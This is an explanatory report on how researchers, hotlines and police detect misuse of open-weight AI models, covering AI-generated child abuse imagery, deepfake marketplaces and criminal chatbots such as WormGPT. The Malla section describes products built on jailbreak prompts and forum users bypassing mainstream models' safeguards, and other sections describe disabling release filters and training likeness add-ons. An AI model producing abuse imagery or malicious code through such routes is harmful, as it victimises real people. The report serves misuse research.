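# How outsiders detect misuse of AI models they cannot monitor

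## What can outsiders still observe once a model runs out of its developer's sight?

An AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. A computer with this file can turn a prompt into text, an image or a video. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let people use the model over the internet. Others publish it so that anyone can download and run the model. These are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Few of them are fully open source, since developers usually hold back the training code and data. This hardly matters for misuse, because running a model requires neither.

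Outsiders are people and organizations that look for misuse without access to users' prompts, outputs or logs. They include researchers, journalists, security firms, police and hotlines that take reports of illegal images. The developer of an open-weight model also becomes an outsider when it publishes the weights.

Outsiders can still look for many kinds of misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which covers both real and AI-generated material). *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped prepare, finds that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery is well documented, but that systematic data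 on its prevalence and severity is still limited.

### What a provider can log

A hosted service is a website, app, bot or API (an interface through which other programs send requests) that runs a model for its users. Every request passes through the operator's machines, so the operator can record the prompt, the output, the time and the account used. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute and MIT, that a provider of a closed model can therefore detect malicious prompts and block illegal outputs at the point of access. The provider can also check who its customers are and enforce its usage policy against them.

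A provider's logs also include failed attempts at misuse. If someone asks for a nude picture of a named schoolteacher and the service refuses, the provider has a record of the request, but an outsider searching for pictures will find nothing because none was made.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, acknowledges that providers of closed models also see little of what customers finally do with the outputs. People have misused closed models too, but the providers of those models can monitor use in a way that developers can't when others run a model themselves.

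Local use means running a model on hardware the user controls, so no provider sees the prompts or outputs. A developer can release content filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for the user to disable. The developer can also require contact details and acceptance of a policy before the download. This shows who obtained the file, as Mai and colleagues observe, but doesn't control what that person does with it. It also doesn't cover people who get a copy from somewhere else. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 paper on release decisions, lists copying, modification, independent hosting and redistribution among the activities the developer can't see.

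Developers cannot recall a model for the same reason. A website can take it down, which stops many casual users, but copies already downloaded keep working. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, had over three million downloads a month from a single site when Casper and colleagues wrote. Contracts provide limited help. Permissive open-source licences leave little legal room for restricting downstream use, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Even when the original developer sets restrictions, modified versions often reappear without them, as Tse and colleagues note.

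Downloading a model and running it on one's own machines is not in itself evidence of misuse. A hospital or law firm may do so to keep sensitive data off anyone else's servers, which Bengio and colleagues count among the benefits of open weights. Participants in workshops run by NIST, the US standards agency, raised the related worry that monitoring AI systems after deployment may itself infringe privacy (NIST, 2026).

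A third party can also run an open-weight model on its own servers and sell access. The host can log everything, which the original developer cannot do. If the host keeps no records, a later search of the server will recover little about past use. But the host needs customers, so it needs a web address, advertising and usually a way to take payment. Researchers have mapped this infrastructure for services that undress people in photographs. Outsiders can therefore learn that such a service exists and roughly how it does business, but nothing about individual requests. When someone runs a model locally, even the existence of the set-up may stay hidden.

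### One misuse from download to harm

In a hypothetical case, a man wants fake nude pictures of a colleague. These would be non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of a real adult made or shared without that person's consent.

He first has to obtain a model, usually from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people upload and download models and add-ons. His download raises the hub's download counter by one. Researchers who crawl hubs, collecting their public pages automatically, can see the counter but can't distinguish his download from an illustrator's.

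Next he may adapt the model. The common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The resulting add-on file, also called a LoRA, specialises the larger model, for instance in one person's likeness. He can do this on a home computer, without leaving a bill or an account with a cloud company. Outsiders can't crawl a LoRA he keeps to himself, but if he uploads it to a hub, a crawl can collect its name, description, sample images and the base model he says it belongs to.

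Some people go on to offer a tool to others, for example by selling the model file or setting up a nudify service, an online service that turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nude or sexual images. Sellers have to let buyers find them, so outsiders can observe this stage. Security firms and researchers read listings in underground marketplaces, and analysts estimate how many people visit a website.

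An offender may also talk to others in forums, where people ask for help, compare results and share what they know. Mai and colleagues cite studies of communities that circulate manuals and tutorials. Investigators who read these forums can learn about offenders' methods and intentions before any image reaches the open internet.

Then he shares the output, perhaps in a group chat, perhaps on a public platform. Platforms and hotlines can compare uploaded pictures with lists of known ones by means of perceptual hashes, short codes computed from an image's appearance so that near-identical copies get near-identical codes. A freshly made picture is on no list until someone has found it once. Whoever finds it also has to work out that a model made it, and people who post such pictures rarely explain how they produced them. (Some developers build watermarks or other identifying marks into their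 models' output, with mixed durability.)

The last possible trace is a complaint from the colleague, which does not depend on any of the earlier traces. She may never find out about the pictures, but if she does, she may complain to the platform, a hotline, the police or a journalist.

Real cases often skip stages. A customer of a nudify service, for example, neither obtains nor adapts a model. Someone who does everything on one computer and shows no one the results adds one to a download count, but outsiders discover them only by accident, such as when police seize the computer for another reason or when the person has left a server open to the internet.

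The type of misuse also changes which stages leave traces. NCII depicts a real, identifiable person who could complain, but in some jurisdictions CSAM includes wholly synthetic depictions of a child who never existed, and then there is no victim to report the picture. Where the imagery does draw on real children, the harm occurs before anyone shares it. Mai and colleagues treat generating a new image as itself a revictimisation, and in England and Wales creating one is already an offence. Any method that begins with shared files can therefore detect this harm only after it has occurred. The victim of a scam letter knows that the money is gone and may well report it, but the letter may contain no sign that a language model wrote it.

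### How far the indirect signals reach

Mai and colleagues consider a regulator who wants to know how widely people use a given open-weight model to make NCII or CSAM, and where to step in first. They find two sources of evidence. One is the ecosystem in which models circulate, with its download counts, declared base models, sample images and payment channels. The other is the output, once somebody has shared it.

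One weakness of the ecosystem signals is that uploaders supply many of them. They write the description, pick the sample images and declare which model their add-on derives from, and they can lie about all of it. Many tools that people use to make nude imagery are not labeled as such, and a general image editor that can also undress people would not stand out. The signals also disappear when models move to file-sharing sites, private forums or messaging channels. This last limit seems the most serious because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to move, so a crawl of public sites will over-represent careless uploaders.

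Researchers can, in principle, check the uploader's claims independently by comparing the weights of two models to infer whether one descends from the other. With the methods that Casper and colleagues reviewed, doing this across a hub the size of Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and potentially thousands of new models arrive each day. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares such tracing methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a determined person can get around it. Tracing also works only once investigators have found a model to examine.

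Tse and colleagues propose three substitutes for direct observation. Developers can study abuse on comparable closed systems to infer what people probably do with downloaded ones, monitor modified versions that others host publicly, and pool early warnings and incident reports. They write that these techniques can reveal classes of misuse but do not close the visibility gap. The inference from closed systems seems the weakest of the three, because people who expect a closed service to refuse or report them have a motive to go elsewhere. The abuse that remains on closed services may therefore not be representative of how people misuse downloaded models.

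Developers have written little about any of this. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families and a handful of image and video generators that have been used to make deepfakes. They found no mention of methods for tracing the models after release, though they caution that a developer may have done something and not reported it. Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms and downstream deployers the main remaining means of checking customers and monitoring use. A hub that requires a login has a record of which account downloaded which model, but outsiders see only the total number of downloads.

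### From traces to a count

Suppose an outsider has searched for a year and found 100 cases. What that number means depends on everything that had to happen before a case could enter the count:

observed cases = acts × share leaving a findable trace × share of traces found × share recognised as AI-made

Each share applies to what is left after the one before. With invented numbers, let there be 10,000 acts of misuse in a year. One in five leaves a trace that an outsider could find, searchers find one in ten of those traces, and they recognise half of the finds as the work of a model:

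10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 100

Suppose the hotline now doubles its staff. As long as most traces remain unfound, twice the effort will find about twice as many, so the third term rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the count from 100 to 200. A newspaper could truthfully report that detected cases had doubled, even though the number of acts is still 10,000. The count would also have been 200 if misuse had doubled and the staff had stayed the same, so readers can't tell from the count alone which of the two happened.

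Searching harder also helps only up to a point. In this example, 8,000 of the acts leave no trace, so even perfect searching and recognition would find only 2,000 cases. An estimate of total acts based on the number of cases found is only as accurate as the shares used to calculate it. If the share leaving a trace were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same 100 cases would imply 100,000 acts.

The share of AI-generated pictures that investigators recognise can change without anyone intending it. As the pictures become harder to tell from photographs, investigators will recognise fewer of them, so the number of detected cases can fall even while misuse grows. Publicity about AI fakes raises that share, because people start to suspect pictures they would once have assumed were photographs.

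The formula is a simplification that counts each act once, although one picture may appear on fifty sites, and ignores false alarms, such as real photographs that investigators mistake for generated ones. It can still help us interpret real figures. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, reported 26,385% more AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025 than in 2024, or about 265 times as many, a figure that Mai and colleagues cite. If each video counts as one act and the three shares multiplied together came to one in a hundred in 2024, better detection could explain at most a hundredfold rise, because their product cannot exceed one. The number of acts must then have grown more than two and a half times. If the product was one in a thousand, better detection could in theory explain the whole rise. A 265-fold improvement in detection within a year is hard to believe, so a good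 part of the increase is probably real, but we cannot tell how large a part from the percentage alone.

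## What do investigators learn from offenders' forums?

Much of what investigators know about AI-generated CSAM comes from forums on the dark web. Search engines do not index these forums, and people can reach them only with software such as the Tor browser, which hides the location of visitors and site operators. Members talk openly because they feel anonymous and believe the police are unable or unwilling to find them, according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023).

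### Reading, joining and taking over a forum

Hotlines, researchers and security companies can all collect what members post on a forum without joining the conversation, but the law limits what they may collect. IWF has legal permission to view and keep abuse images, so its analysts can assess the images directly. University researchers usually lack that permission and may have to work from a text-only copy of the forum.

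An investigator who joins under a false identity can also ask questions and receive private messages. This is police work, and in the UK undercover officers need authorisation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. A researcher or journalist who did this could easily commit an offence, for instance if members expected newcomers to contribute pictures. The IWF covers publicly accessible parts of the internet and leaves peer-to-peer networks, encrypted chats and most paywalled material to the police.

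Police can also take over a forum. In 2015 the FBI seized a dark web forum named Playpen and kept it running for about two weeks. Under a warrant, it used code that made visitors' computers reveal their real internet addresses. Whoever controls a forum's server may also be able to read private messages and see which accounts read without posting. The obvious objection is that the site keeps distributing abuse images while the police run it.

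Police publish little of what they learn by these methods. The IWF drew on police intelligence for its 2023 report but took its examples from the open and dark web. Most of what the public knows about AI misuse in forums therefore comes from reading the forums.

### One forum, counted twice

IWF's best-known figures come from a single forum. IWF analysts identified all 20,254 AI-generated images that members posted there in September 2023. The forum had sections for AI material, which probably made this easier than elsewhere. One analyst said some images would be hard to tell from photographs even for someone who knew they were AI-generated.

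IWF then selected the 11,108 images that seemed most likely to be criminal. The other 9,146 either showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours checking the selected images against two British laws, or about 28 seconds per image. They found that 2,978 were criminal. Of these, 2,562 looked enough like photographs to fall under the Protection of Children Act 1978, which treats them like real abuse photographs. The other 416 fell under a 2009 law on non-photographic images, such as drawings and cartoons.

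IWF repeated the exercise on the same forum from 9 March to 7 April 2024 and published the results in *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024). This time the analysts removed duplicates and assessed every remaining image.

| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images posted, including duplicates | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 (those most likely to be criminal) | 12,148 (all, without duplicates) |
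| Judged criminal | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| Criminal share of images assessed | 27% | 29% |
| Criminal share of images posted | 15% | 25% |
| AI videos posted | 0 | 9 |

The 27% and 29% are not directly comparable, because the 27% is a share of images that IWF had already picked out as suspicious, while the 29% is a share of all images left after it removed duplicates. As a share of all posted images, criminal images rose from 15% in 2023 to 25% in 2024, a much larger change. This comparison is still rough, because the 2024 count of criminal images excludes duplicates and the 2023 count may not. If the 2023 count included some, the true increase was larger. If the 2023 selection missed some criminal images, it was smaller.

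These percentages describe one forum, whose users, according to IWF, preferred milder imagery and pictures of girls. They do not measure how much AI-generated CSAM exists. A few regular posters supplied large batches, so the totals could change considerably if one of them left or changed what he made. The other images were not necessarily harmless. More than half of the images that analysts ruled out in 2023 showed children without sexual activity. In 2024, analysts looked more closely at the legal images of children and classed 42% of them as sexually exploitative.

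The results do support the narrower conclusion that the images' technical quality improved. The share of photorealistic criminal images in the most severe legal category rose from 22% to 32%. IWF suggests that posters had become better at generating complicated scenes with several people, which had been difficult to produce with image models. Some of the rise could also be due to changes in who was posting between the two months.

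### From 13 videos to 3,443

IWF's yearly totals count material in the reports it processes, which are mostly webpages that the public has flagged or analysts have found. In 2023, IWF acted on only 51 reports of criminal AI material. That figure excludes the forum study, which found almost 3,000 criminal images from a single month on one forum, so the yearly figure alone would have made the problem look tiny.

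In 2025 the hotline recorded 491 reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM, up from 193 in 2024, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The reports contained 8,029 criminal images and videos, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos the year before.

The 265-fold rise alone doesn't show whether misuse increased or detection improved, but IWF's other figures help somewhat. If the hotline had worked much harder, the total number of reports its analysts assessed should also have jumped, but IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) gives a rise of only 6%. The analysts could still have spent more of their time looking for AI material, in which case we would expect them to find more AI images as well as more videos.

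IWF analysts seem to have found fewer AI-generated still images in 2025 than in 2024. IWF gives a total of 15,036 AI-generated items for the two years together, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024. Without the videos, that is roughly 6,990 still images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025, a fall of about a third. This fits the analysts' account that people moved from making images to making videos when several open video models came out in 2025. The fall is hard to explain by extra searching alone, unless the analysts also moved to places where people mainly share videos. IWF does say that its total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports.

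The starting figure of 13 is also a doubtful measure of how many videos were in circulation. IWF found nine AI videos on one forum in one month of 2024, though it does not say how many were criminal. Because the base is so small, finding a few dozen more videos in 2024 would have made the 265-fold increase much smaller. People also often share AI material in bulk, so a single find can add many items to the count.

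I would therefore trust the direction of the change much more than its size. Realistic AI videos went from rare to common in the material IWF sees at about the time the tools for making them became widely available. They made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos IWF confirmed in 2025. IWF warns against treating its findings as a measure of global prevalence.

### What members write about

Researchers read offenders' conversations to find out why people make abuse images with AI and how they learn to do it, because counting the images reveals little about either. For *Artificial intelligence-produced child sexual abuse material*, Deanna Davy and Samantha Lundrigan of Anglia Ruskin University searched a text-only collection of dark web posts held by Voyager, a commercial platform. On 25 January 2024, they searched its English-language material from 2023 for "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

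The search returned 19,951 results from ten forums, including 9,238 posts. The same forums had 719,358 English-language posts that year, so the search matched about 1.3% of them. The true share of posts about AI may be higher, since the search would miss posts that name only a program or a model. More than a third of the results came from one forum.

Davy and Lundrigan then read 600 results and grouped passages by theme. This method can show that an attitude or practice exists, but not how common it is. They found members who taught themselves from ordinary online tutorials, asked more experienced members for help and encouraged others to try. Some used abuse material they already had. Others disliked AI images because the children were not real, and a few wanted them banned from the forum.

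Such conversations can give early warning. In the posts from 2023, members hoped for chatbots that would play a child. In 2025 IWF found companion sites that offered explicit chats with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images alongside them. Members also followed previews of commercial video models in early 2024 and asked when they could use them, a year before IWF recorded its large rise in videos. But these examples are easy to pick out in hindsight. Members wish for many things, and nobody has counted how many of their predictions failed.

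Discussions about tools are probably more dependable, because members need working advice from each other. In 2023 the forums IWF examined overwhelmingly favoured an open image model that people could run on their own computers. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that some forums now ban members who try to make CSAM with cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because they fear the activity could be traced.

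Investigators also learn from forums which models people share. IWF found 202 models available on one dark web forum it examined in December 2025. Some reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young athletes, and others specialised in particular sexual acts. In 2023, IWF had counted just over 100 posts that claimed to share such models on one forum. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts models and the other counts posts, and the forums may be different. Neither figure measures how often people used the models. Still, investigators who find a model of a known victim can infer that new images of that victim are likely, even before they find any.

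The image files can also contain metadata, such as the prompt or the name of the model. In the 2024 study, 1,675 of the 12,148 images still had useful metadata. Of the 1,290 that identified the main model, at least 897 came from models freely available on public sites. IWF cautions that a few people probably posted these images, so the result may not apply to the rest.

### Requests on an open website

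Offenders also gather on the ordinary web. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on 4chan, a public website where most people post without a username. On this board, some users post a photograph of a person and ask for a sexual image, and others make one. The researchers collected archived threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026, containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 images and videos.

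The researchers used software to sort the images. One program picked out sexual images, and another checked for signs of AI generation. A third checked for photographs in which AI had replaced only the clothing, which the second program tends to miss. The researchers checked 200 of the 8,203 videos by hand and found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all the videos as such. This gave 24,105 items in total.

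Next they asked an AI model whether each item showed a celebrity, a category that included influencers with more than 10,000 followers. A second AI check had to confirm the label. By this method, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities. The classifier agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 test images. If a similar share of all labels is wrong and every error is in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as about 44% or as high as about 68%. The second check may also have caused some little-known influencers to be counted as non-celebrities.

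The 55.8% is a share of images and videos, and the corresponding share of people would probably be higher. Cui and colleagues found 2,700 celebrities, and the 50 most targeted accounted for 38% of all celebrity items. People who were not celebrities each appeared in only a few items.

Cui and colleagues compare their result with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that offenders have shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. The comparison is weak because the earlier research covered different places, such as public collections of models and a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets. Cui and colleagues argue that those places hide ordinary victims. If so, much of the difference could come from where researchers looked. A real shift is plausible, because some tools now need only one photograph of the target, but showing it would require counts from the same board in different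 years.

The requests are perhaps the most valuable part of the study, because they show what people wanted before anyone made it. The researchers identified 16,876 requests, about 75% of which concerned people who were not celebrities. Face-matching software found a response to 23% of all requests, probably an underestimate because the software misses unclear faces. Investigators would not see most of these requests on a site that shows only finished images.

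The board also shows that much of the activity depends on a few people. About a fifth of the items came from 61 named accounts, one of which posted 780. Requests rose when this account opened new threads. Some of these posters asked for the target's name and her relationship to the requester. Seventeen gave others technical advice, and some used free images to advertise paid work elsewhere.

Many users want to make the images themselves. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analyzed 282,154 posts on 4chan and found that about 31% of request posts mentioned a resource such as a model or add-on. LoRAs, models and file-sharing services made up two-thirds of the resources requested. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, however, nearly all the sexual LoRAs made for a particular person depicted female celebrities. Studying only the shared models would therefore give a very different idea of who the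 victims are.

### People and claims that readers miss

Investigators can observe the people who post on a forum, but they cannot count those who only read. The forum IWF examined recorded 261,920 views of threads about AI material in the 2023 study and 319,141 in the 2024 study. Those views could have come from many curious visitors or from a much smaller group that kept returning.

Other conversations take place in invitation-only groups and private messages. Cui and colleagues found links from 4chan to groups on Discord and Telegram but did not follow the activity there. In its 2024 update, IWF described one user, apparently active mainly in encrypted peer-to-peer networks, who had posted links to models of 128 named abuse victims. This suggests that much more circulates in those networks, but one user's collection is not enough to estimate how much.

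Offenders also move between sites. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined the same 4chan board after the deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 and the US House of Representatives passed a bill against non-consensual intimate images. They found on average about 3,300 more posts than in a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. An outsider who had watched only MrDeepFakes would have seen the activity end. For the same reason, the fall in AI images on the forum IWF studied between 2023 and 2024 is not evidence that people were making fewer.

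Forum members may not tell the truth. IWF found a guide whose author claimed to have used fake nudes to blackmail 13-year-old girls into sending real intimate images. This may be true, or he may have wanted to impress other members. Davy and Lundrigan could not check such claims against pictures because their data contained only text. Police who can identify the author may be able to check his devices and look for victims, but someone who only reads the forum cannot.

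Investigators can sometimes partly check forum posts against another source. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025) compared 148 verified reports received by the Greek hotline SafeLine from June to November 2024 with posts on dark web forums where people discussed how to make AI-generated CSAM. Three website domains accounted for 90 of the illegal addresses reported to SafeLine, and all three also appeared in posts on one forum. This confirms that forum members linked to sites that hosted illegal material, but not that the material was AI-generated or that the people who posted the links had made it.

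## What do listings in underground marketplaces reveal?

A listing is a seller's advertisement, usually with a product name, price, description, screenshots and contact details. Listings appear in the sales sections of hacking forums and on dark web markets that work much like ordinary online shops.

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) used listings to study products that offer a language model for criminal uses such as writing malware, phishing emails or scam websites. "Malla" is their name for a malicious application built on a language model. The data are from 2023, so the products are no longer current, but the study is still useful because the researchers bought and tested some of them.

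### From 13,353 listings to 14 products

The researchers picked five dark web markets and four forums that deal in malicious code and other computer services. They wrote scrapers, programs that open pages and save the contents, and searched for 145 terms related to language models. Some sites logged the scrapers out or used puzzles to check that the visitor was human, so the researchers watched for error codes and odd page sizes and solved the puzzles by hand.

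Researchers collected 13,353 listings between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. GPT-4 made a first selection, and the researchers then checked the text and images. This left 25 listings for 14 products. One vendor had posted 11 of the 25, so the number of listings is a poor measure of the number of sellers.

Automatic filters tend to find what their makers had in mind. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding from 97,895 forum threads. About four in five of its picks were relevant. But when the researchers also read random samples, they found other uses of AI that were far more common, and the filter had left these out entirely.

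The Malla study counted 212 malicious services, but only 14 of them came from underground sites. The other 198 were chatbots that people had set up on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites for building and sharing them. The researchers searched both sites, flagged suspicious bots and sent each one a set of malicious requests, making each request three times. A bot counted if it gave one usable answer out of three, so the total includes many bots that failed most of the time. On average, the Poe bots returned code for only 37% of requests for malicious code.

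To test the 14 underground products, the researchers first asked each seller for a free sample and paid only if they didn't get one. They obtained two products for free and bought seven. One seller grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and never sent anything. Such purchases give money to criminals, and the researchers agreed on rules for them with their university's ethics board.

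### Whose model was behind the product?

Few sellers had trained their own model. Lin and colleagues identified the underlying model in different ways depending on how the seller delivered the product. Two products came as source code that showed which model the product called. For products on a website, the researchers watched the data passing between their browser and the server. One seller had put a demonstration copy on Poe, where the hosting page showed the model.

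For three products, the researchers had clues about the underlying model but no proof. They repeatedly sent 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models and collected 15,114 answers. They used these to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to identify which model had produced an answer. It reached 87% precision and recall in tests, and its results for the three products agreed with the other clues. But it could only choose among the six candidates, so it would have misidentified a product that ran on any other model.

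| Product | Advertised price | Underlying model | Requests for malicious code that produced code which compiled and passed a virus scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts only | 22% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts only | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 5% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 19% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% |
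| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 52% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 (inferred) | 63% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (inferred) | 21% |

The Malla study identified the underlying model for 205 products, including bots on Poe and FlowGPT. These products used eight models, only two of which were open-weight. FreedomGPT used one, and two bots on FlowGPT used the other, Pygmalion-13B, so only three of the 205 products, or about 1.5%, used an open-weight model.

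Lin and colleagues report that sellers often used "uncensored" models, but they include OpenAI's two Davinci models in that category because they lacked the safeguards of later ones. Customers could reach Davinci only through OpenAI's servers, so WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired both models in January 2024. Retiring a model would not have stopped a product that ran on downloaded weights.

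The 1.5% figure is a poor measure of how often criminals used open-weight models. People who built bots on Poe or FlowGPT used the models those sites offered, and 174 of the 198 bots ran on GPT-3.5. The two open-weight models also did worse than Davinci in the researchers' tests, so sellers in 2023 had good reason to prefer OpenAI's models.

### How well the products worked

Higher prices did not mean better products. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse than the $10 Evil-GPT at nearly everything. Performance also varied among products with the same underlying model, as the three that ran on GPT-3.5 scored 5%, 19% and 67% on malicious code.

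Code that compiles may still be useless. The researchers asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software and received 50. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked when run against the real software. Eight of them just printed a description of the flaw. A few programs succeeded against training software with deliberate weaknesses, which suggests that the products could produce textbook attacks but couldn't adapt them to a particular target.

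The phishing emails weren't very good either. In a test with 83 people, participants flagged 78% of the products' emails and 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. They also flagged more than a third of the genuine emails, so they may have been more suspicious than people are at home. The test left out sender addresses, which often reveal that an email is phishing. The result applies to models that developers have long since replaced.

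Lin and colleagues also compared the products' output with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 phishing webpages, and found nothing similar enough to suggest a common origin. I would give this result little weight, because a language model rarely writes the same email twice and 71 emails is a tiny sample.

### Hype, resale and plain fraud

Even a successful seller's income can reveal little about how many people used the product. The researchers found two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses, which received 84 payments worth $28,325 in less than two months of 2023. The amounts matched the advertised prices, so the payments apparently came from customers and give a rough idea of WormGPT's income. But the researchers had also paid and received nothing, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

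Buyers reported similar scams by the sellers of FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD. They made these complaints in separate discussions, not in the listings. An investigator who reads only the listings would judge the sellers too favourably.

In the Cambridge work, Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a database of posts from cybercrime forums, for AI terms. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025, and selected about 3,200 for close reading. They later added a smaller sample that runs to July 2026. The figure of over 100 million posts in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* refers to the whole database.

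Sellers advertised criminal chatbots on most of the major forums until late 2024. Forum users mostly responded by asking for free access, speculating about the future of hacking or complaining that the code didn't work. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products to learn hacking or build working tools. Users who claimed to be the developers of one widely publicised product eventually admitted that it was an unrestricted chatbot running on GPT-J 6B, a free open-weight model. They blamed the media for making it sound more dangerous than it was.

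Discussion of such products has declined since early 2024. Forum members turned to bypassing mainstream models' safeguards, and from late 2024 complained that any method they found stopped working within days. Some then moved to open-weight models on their own computers. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so a method that works once keeps working, but these users found the models slower and much less capable. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* likewise reports that most criminals try to get more out of existing models and tools instead of building their own. ReliaQuest is a security company and might profit from alarm, so this undramatic conclusion is somewhat more believable.

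In 2026, sellers mostly offer access to ordinary AI products. Forum members resell accounts on the main chatbot services, and many want cheap premium accounts because they run into usage limits. Since January, Hughes and colleagues have seen a marked increase in scams, typically by people who claim to resell access to Anthropic's Claude but don't have it. The researchers found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model.

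*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark web forum Dread, suggests that people seldom mention AI when discussing the later stages of a crime. It divides fraud into six stages. Most of the AI discussion was in the stage called Capability, while Execution and Extraction together had only 8 mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events. Few people may have used AI to commit the frauds, or those who did may not have mentioned it, since a fraudster describing how he got the money out has little reason to say which program he used to write his emails.

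### A market where the buyers advertised

On MrDeepFakes, the deepfake site that closed in 2025, buyers posted requests and sellers answered them. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the site did little to enforce its own rules, such as the one limiting videos to well-known celebrities.

The researchers collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023, when it offered 42,986 sexual deepfake videos. They downloaded the text but no images or videos. They decided against buying the site's tokens to trace its income, because the purchase would have funded the site.

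The forum contained 830 paid requests from 707 buyers, and 95% of the requests received a reply, though a reply did not necessarily lead to a video. One seller answered 531 requests, and the busiest sellers often posted the same short message under many requests. Over 90% of the buyers made only one public request, perhaps because they had found a seller and continued in private. As Han and colleagues point out, the public pages probably understate the amount of activity.

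Prices appeared in only 58 posts, because most people negotiated privately. They averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500, but the top figure is misleading because it was a moderator's estimate of what a film effects specialist would charge for a scene the moderator considered impossible to make with AI. Some sellers warned buyers against anything under about $50, though they had an interest in saying so.

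Unlike most sellers' listings, the requests also include the buyers' reasons. Han and colleagues read a random sample of 263 requests. In nearly a quarter, buyers openly connected the request with their own sexual pleasure. Some wanted to humiliate the woman, including one who hoped a video would "humble her". In 7%, buyers claimed to be doing the community a favour, for instance by filling a gap in the site's collection. A few described the videos as art.

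About 11% of the sampled requests didn't name the target, and in eight of these the buyer said the person wasn't a celebrity. In one case the target was apparently the buyer's partner. The buyer later publicly thanked the seller for a finished video, made from a few photos, so this deal clearly went through. On 4chan, by contrast, most of the requests that Cui and colleagues identified targeted people who weren't celebrities. MrDeepFakes banned such requests, and even a badly enforced ban probably led some buyers to withhold the target's identity or ask elsewhere.

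### Why capable users have nothing to buy

A listing shows that someone wants to sell a product, but not that anyone has bought it or that it still exists. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings in the Malla study were still online, but only four of the nine products the researchers had tested still worked. But a single listing can bring in thousands of customers. FlowGPT, unusually, publishes usage figures for each bot. Its malicious bots averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary bots. Much of this use could be curiosity, and a few very popular bots could account for most of the average.

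The people most able to misuse AI may never appear in underground marketplaces. Someone who can run an open-weight model at home already has what the sellers of criminal chatbots offer, and doesn't need to answer an advertisement or make a traceable payment. The customers are mostly people who lack the skill, hardware or patience to run a model themselves. If more of them learn to do so, the market will shrink even if misuse grows.

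Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could see only open forums, and that successful criminals may prefer not to talk. They still think that if AI had given hackers a large advantage, someone would by now be selling tools or guides based on it. This argument is reasonable for cybercrime, where people have long sold services to each other, but much weaker for someone who makes sexual images only for himself.

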